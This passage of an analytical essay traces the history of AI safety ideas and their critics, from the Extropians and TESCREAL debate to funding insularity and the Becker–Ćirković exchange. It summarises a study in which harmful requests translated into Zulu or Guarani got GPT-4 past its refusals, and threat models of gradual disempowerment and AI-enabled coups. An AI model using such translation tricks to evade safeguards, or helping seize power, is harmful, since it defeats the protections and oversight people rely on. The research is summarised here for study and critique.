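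Lanier thought these people treated everything as information. On that view, a mind is something like a file, and anyone who can back theirs up becomes immortal. Darwin's theory then suggests that information can evolve without limit, so nothing people care about now is as important as what the process will eventually produce. An economy is also an information system, as real and deserving as a person, and it may deserve even more because it contains people. Lanier believed this view allowed someone like Gingrich to let the poor suffer "for entirely new reasons".

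He replied that information doesn't exist until somebody interprets it: "To a Martian, a Macintosh is the same as a toaster." So people who describe a society or a mind as an information system have already built in their own culture's prejudices about what counts.

Lanier's criticism fits Yudkowsky's 1998 views well, since he then thought it would be immoral to make sure that a superintelligence was kind to people, but it fits his later views badly. It also seems unfair to Drexler, who worked hard to imagine defences that would keep people alive. Lanier had found a real pattern of thought, but he, like later critics, attributed it to people who disagreed about nearly everything else.

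### Work and who gains

Vinge wrote about the future of work, though futurists have been charged with ignoring it. His 1993 essay listed signs that the singularity was near, including the automation of higher and higher levels of work, which would leave the truly productive jobs to a shrinking elite. He expected the old predictions of technological unemployment to finally come true. In *Extropy* in 1994, Hanson argued that if people could copy minds onto computers, the copies would compete for jobs until wages fell to little more than the cost of running them. Moravec suggested taxing automated industries and gradually lowering the pension age until the payments supported most of the population.

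"The Long Boom" did worse, since Schwartz and Leyden's list of ten dangers left out the possibility that the gains might go to a few people. The closest item was a social backlash, which they feared because it could stop progress.

Early AI safety researchers paid little attention to job loss, mainly because it seems minor compared with extinction. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* did compare workers to horses, whose numbers collapsed once engines could do their job. A larger change came in January 2025, when Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues published "Gradual Disempowerment". "Gradual Disempowerment" argues that governments and companies look after people partly because they need people's labour, taxes and cooperation. If AI supplies all three, people could lose control of their future without any AI rebelling. This gave AI safety researchers a reason to study job loss as a possible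 route to losing control.

The politics have changed too. About 55% of the alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey called themselves progressive, whereas most of the Extropians polled in 2002 were libertarians or anarchists. The alignment researchers did value liberty more and compassion less than effective altruists did. That resembles the Extropian outlook, but computing in general might attract people with those values.

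### Clients, patrons and companies

GBN had little reason to ask whether large companies were too powerful, because large companies paid for its work. Its scenario exercises were meant to help clients do well in several possible futures, not to consider whether the public would be better off if those clients were weaker. The Extropians thought constantly about concentrated power, but they usually meant the state. Barbrook and Cameron had criticized this neglect of corporate power in "The Californian Ideology".

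AI safety began with a similar dependence on rich patrons, Thiel above all. It now also depends on the companies it is supposed to restrain. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how, from about 2022, companies tightened control over what their researchers could publish. A former OpenAI employee recalled an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff, whose comments mostly concerned how a paper would look. This discouraged people from starting projects they might not be able to publish. A former researcher there also said that claims about how good AI would be were held to a much lower standard than claims about its downsides.

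Some critics go further and treat talk of superintelligence as advertising. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* traces the revival of the term "artificial general intelligence" to the 2010s, when companies such as OpenAI took it up, and notes that it later became central to their marketing. Investors who hear that a product might be dangerously powerful also hear that it is powerful. Marketing explains the companies' enthusiasm for the subject better than it explains the original worry. Yudkowsky was warning about superintelligence before any company had one to sell, and the ban he now wants would end the companies' most ambitious plans.

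Researchers have started to treat the leaders of AI companies as a possible danger in their own right. In "AI-Enabled Coups" (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described how a small group, including the heads of an AI company, could seize power by using AI systems loyal to them in place of soldiers and officials who might refuse orders. This work has narrowed the gap in the literature, but people outside the companies still depend on them for permission to study their most capable models closely.

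### Harms already happening

AI hardly worked in the 1990s, so there was little to say about its harms. The Extropians did care about one present harm, ageing, which More regarded as a catastrophe. But they expected new technology to end it, so they had the same reason as everyone else on the list to concentrate on the future.

AI safety kept this habit after AI came into ordinary use. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' systems for guessing a person's sex from a photograph. The systems misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The people who studied such failures mostly called their field AI ethics, and it developed apart from AI safety, with separate conferences and funders. TIME reports that Gebru's research institute, DAIR, also studies the poorly paid workers, many of them in poorer countries, whom AI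 companies rely on. Gebru believes the industry makes a concerted effort to hide these workers.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) would prefer to count any project that aims to reduce harm from AI as AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, they point out that people in the field tend to reserve the term for work on catastrophes that future systems might cause. Under the broader definition, research on bias or privacy would compete on its merits with research on loss of control.

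The usual defence is that the difference is about facts. In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, a reply to Gebru and her co-author Torres, Brennan writes that somebody who thinks AI might wipe out humanity in 30 years will worry more about AI, and somebody who doesn't will worry more about climate change. This seems right about individuals, but it is less satisfying as a defence of a whole field, because people's beliefs about the facts also depend on whom they talk to.

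Governments have done more than researchers to bring the two subjects together. The first full *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, covered loss of control alongside bias, privacy, job losses and the dominance of a few companies. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, led the work with about a hundred experts.

### Views from outside rich countries

GBN drew on a wider range of people than the other circles did. It helped send Will Baker around the world to interview teenagers, published the South African scenarios from Mont Fleur, and held seminars in Rio de Janeiro. The Observer described the Extropians in 1995 as programmers, philosophy graduates, scientists and libertarians, most of them American.

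Critics of longtermism point to a remark in Nick Beckstead's 2013 doctoral thesis, one of the earliest full defences of the view. Beckstead wrote that saving a life in a rich country now seemed to him substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because richer countries have more influence over the long run. Few people have acted on this, and effective altruists outside alignment research told AE Studio that global health was among the most promising causes, ahead of AI risk. But someone from a poor country would probably have been quicker to ask whether an argument that led to this conclusion was mistaken.

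The omission also had technical consequences. In 2023 Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach at Brown University translated harmful requests into languages with little text online, such as Zulu and Guarani, and sent them to OpenAI's GPT-4. The model had refused nearly all of the requests in English, but it gave a harmful answer to 79% of them in at least one of the other languages. A safety team with a few Zulu speakers might have found this weakness earlier.

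More countries now take part in the discussion, and its subject has changed as they joined. Britain held the first global AI Safety Summit in 2023. The fourth meeting, which India hosted in February 2026, was called the AI Impact Summit and gave economic development a much larger place on the agenda. Most of the research still happens around London and San Francisco Bay.

### Agreement that feeds on itself

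Members of the 1990s networks promoted one another's work, and AI safety has a similar problem with more money involved. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI, according to Transformer. A small circle of donors close to effective altruism pays for much of the training of new researchers. METR grew out of an organisation founded by Paul Christiano, who used to work at OpenAI, later took a senior safety post in the US government, and is married to an adviser at Coefficient Giving. Researchers share offices, houses and sometimes partners with the people they evaluate.

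Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving. The donors evidently tolerate criticism, but this funding also shows how hard it is to find a well-informed critic they don't pay.

Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied how the community sustains itself through web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They concluded that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. They imagine a student who joins a university club, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, takes a job at an AI company, and then realises that the same community is shaping what the industry and governments think. Any successful field recruits people in a similar way, but AI safety differs in how often outsiders check its results. Transformer quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the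 testing group Apollo Research, saying that three months in AI is like three years elsewhere. Even a fast conference takes roughly three months to publish a paper, and many researchers post their work on LessWrong instead.

Agreement among researchers is weaker evidence when they got the idea from one another. Suppose each of five researchers is twice as likely to reach a conclusion if it is true as if it is false. If they work independently, their agreement multiplies the odds that the conclusion is true by 2⁵, or 32. If four of them took the idea from the fifth, their agreement only doubles the odds. Someone who knows only that all five agree can't tell which case it is.

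Some members also misjudge what the others think. AE Studio asked people for their own opinions and then for their guesses about everyone else's. Effective altruists predicted that other effective altruists would rate AI risk among the most promising causes, but they rated it below global health and animal welfare. Alignment researchers in early 2024 wrongly predicted that most of their colleagues expected artificial general intelligence within five years. AE Studio noticed that funding matched the predicted opinions better than the actual ones. People in such a network may defer to a view because they wrongly think most of the others hold it.

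Transformer also cites researchers who warned that studies of "scheming" AI resemble the ape-language experiments of the 1970s, when people who wanted apes to talk read too much into their gestures. The remedy is ordinary scientific practice, including control conditions and reviewers who expect a different answer. This is getting easier because university students now want to work on the subject. Applications to MATS have risen about twentyfold in three years.

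### The TESCREAL bundle

The broadest criticism of this legacy comes from Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team until 2020, and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist. In 2024 they grouped seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism (a close relative of Extropianism), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that these ideas motivate much of the effort to build artificial general intelligence and descend from the Anglo-American eugenics movement, which tried to improve human heredity by controlling who had children. They also argue that the old prejudices survive in the new movements and lead to systems that harm marginalised people and concentrate power. They propose building systems for defined tasks, which people can test properly, instead of one meant to know everything.

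Some of the evidence linking transhumanism to eugenics is strong. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was president of the British Eugenics Society. In the mid-1990s, Nick Bostrom sent the Extropians' list a message that used a racial slur and claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people. He apologised in January 2023, after hearing that somebody was searching the archive. His 2002 paper on existential risks also listed "dysgenic" pressures, the possibility that less intelligent people would have more children, which was the eugenicists' central fear. He thought the risk was minor, partly because IQ scores had been rising.

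The link from these facts to present-day AI is much weaker. Gebru and Buolamwini found that face-analysis systems performed poorly on darker-skinned women, but the obvious cause was that developers trained and tested them mostly on other people's faces. A developer who had never heard of the Extropians could easily make that mistake. Globaia, in a summary of the argument, notes that many people who work on AI are unaware of these ideologies and that not everyone associated with them believes every part. If so, the ideologies can explain why some founders set out to build general AI, but not much about how the industry behaves.

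Brennan's main objection is that the label groups opponents together. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delaying it costs lives. They share some premises, such as that the future will soon be very strange and that AI will largely decide it. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whom a medieval peasant would see as agreeing about elections and free speech. Outsiders can learn something from these shared premises, but people who hold them need not share a programme. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* quotes Torres's answer, that the effective altruists' and accelerationists' visions of the future are "more or less identical".

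That may be true of the far future, but for the next ten years the two camps want opposite laws. Torres, like Yudkowsky, supports a moratorium on AI research, and so has more in common with him than with Andreessen. Brennan concedes that the discussion needs more people who didn't "obsessively read science fiction novels when they were 16".

### Becker and Ćirković

Adam Becker, a science journalist who trained as a physicist, covers much of the same ground in *More Everything Forever* (2025), with more attention to space and to billionaires. One of his best arguments is against treating Mars settlements as insurance for humanity. An asteroid like the one that ended the age of the dinosaurs would probably kill everyone on Earth, he argues, but Earth would still be the better bet, because everyone on a Mars base that depends on supplies from home would certainly die. This is a serious problem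 for the kind of insurance that Vinge and Musk both wanted. Becker also thinks that humanity's greatest problems are social, so more technology or intelligence won't solve them.

In *The penalty of Adams*, the Serbian astronomer Milan Ćirković (2026) replies that a young colony needs supplies, as a child needs parents, but would later support itself. He is right that Becker judges a permanent project by its first stage. But Ćirković is "almost certain" that independence would follow and doesn't say how long it would take, and the colony would be worth little as insurance until then.

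Ćirković's more basic point is that no future, good or bad, is possible if humanity doesn't survive, so anyone who cares about social justice needs research on extinction too. This is a good reply to critics who dismiss the whole subject, but it doesn't settle how much effort extinction deserves or whether current researchers have picked the right dangers.

He also accuses Becker of contradicting himself by calling superintelligence a fantasy while demanding strict regulation to prevent it, and by saying that people won't leave Earth while complaining about the cost of trying. The charge about space fails, because an impossible project can still waste a great deal of money. The charge about regulation holds only if the rules are meant to stop people building superintelligence, since laws on monopolies or data centres would still have a purpose if nobody could build it. Becker's confidence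 that superintelligence is a fantasy looks like the greater weakness, and that confidence has become harder to share as AI has improved.

Ćirković dismisses the fear that AI will exterminate people as "unsupported nonsense". He thinks that new forms of life seldom wipe out old ones, since bacteria are still thriving, and he quotes Hanson's view that AIs will be humanity's descendants. He defends transhumanism and research on existential risk but rejects the central claim of AI safety, which is good evidence for Brennan's point about the bundle. The comparison with bacteria is not very reassuring, though, because many species died out when people arrived, including most of the large animals of Australia and the Americas.

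### Origins and truth

Becker writes of Silicon Valley's leaders and their "kept futurists". Ćirković points out that Becker had a grant from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, which a rich industrialist set up. If money from the rich discredits an idea, it discredits Becker's ideas as well as the futurists'. It is more sensible to ask whether the patron could have changed the conclusion and, if so, to check the conclusion more carefully.

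Huxley was a eugenicist who popularised transhumanism, but that does not make transhumanists' worry about losing control of machines false or sinister. He was also the first head of UNESCO and helped to found the World Wildlife Fund, and his eugenics does not discredit wildlife conservation. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also invented the correlation methods that researchers now use to measure discrimination. The worry about machines also has older sources, such as Norbert Wiener's 1960 essay, which Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes. Even without those sources, refuting the argument behind the worry would mean finding a false premise.

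History is useful for finding premises that people have stopped noticing, such as the idea that intelligence is a single quantity. Galton wanted to rank people by natural ability, and the psychologist Charles Spearman, who admired him, proposed in 1904 that one general factor lies behind performance on many different tests. Vinge and Yudkowsky then wrote of machines with more intelligence than people, as if one scale continued past the human level. This history gives critics a reason to ask whether such a scale exists for machines.

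A single scale of intelligence seems to exist only roughly. People who do well on one kind of test usually do well on others, so a single score is informative. Current AI models can do research mathematics and still make mistakes on simple tasks that no mathematician would make. Larger models do tend to improve at many things together, so the single scale is not a complete illusion. But a machine could be far ahead of people at breaking into computers and well behind them at judging when to stop. Testing for specific abilities, such as whether a model can deceive people or copy itself to other computers, would therefore reveal more about the risk of losing control than asking whether the model is smarter than a person.
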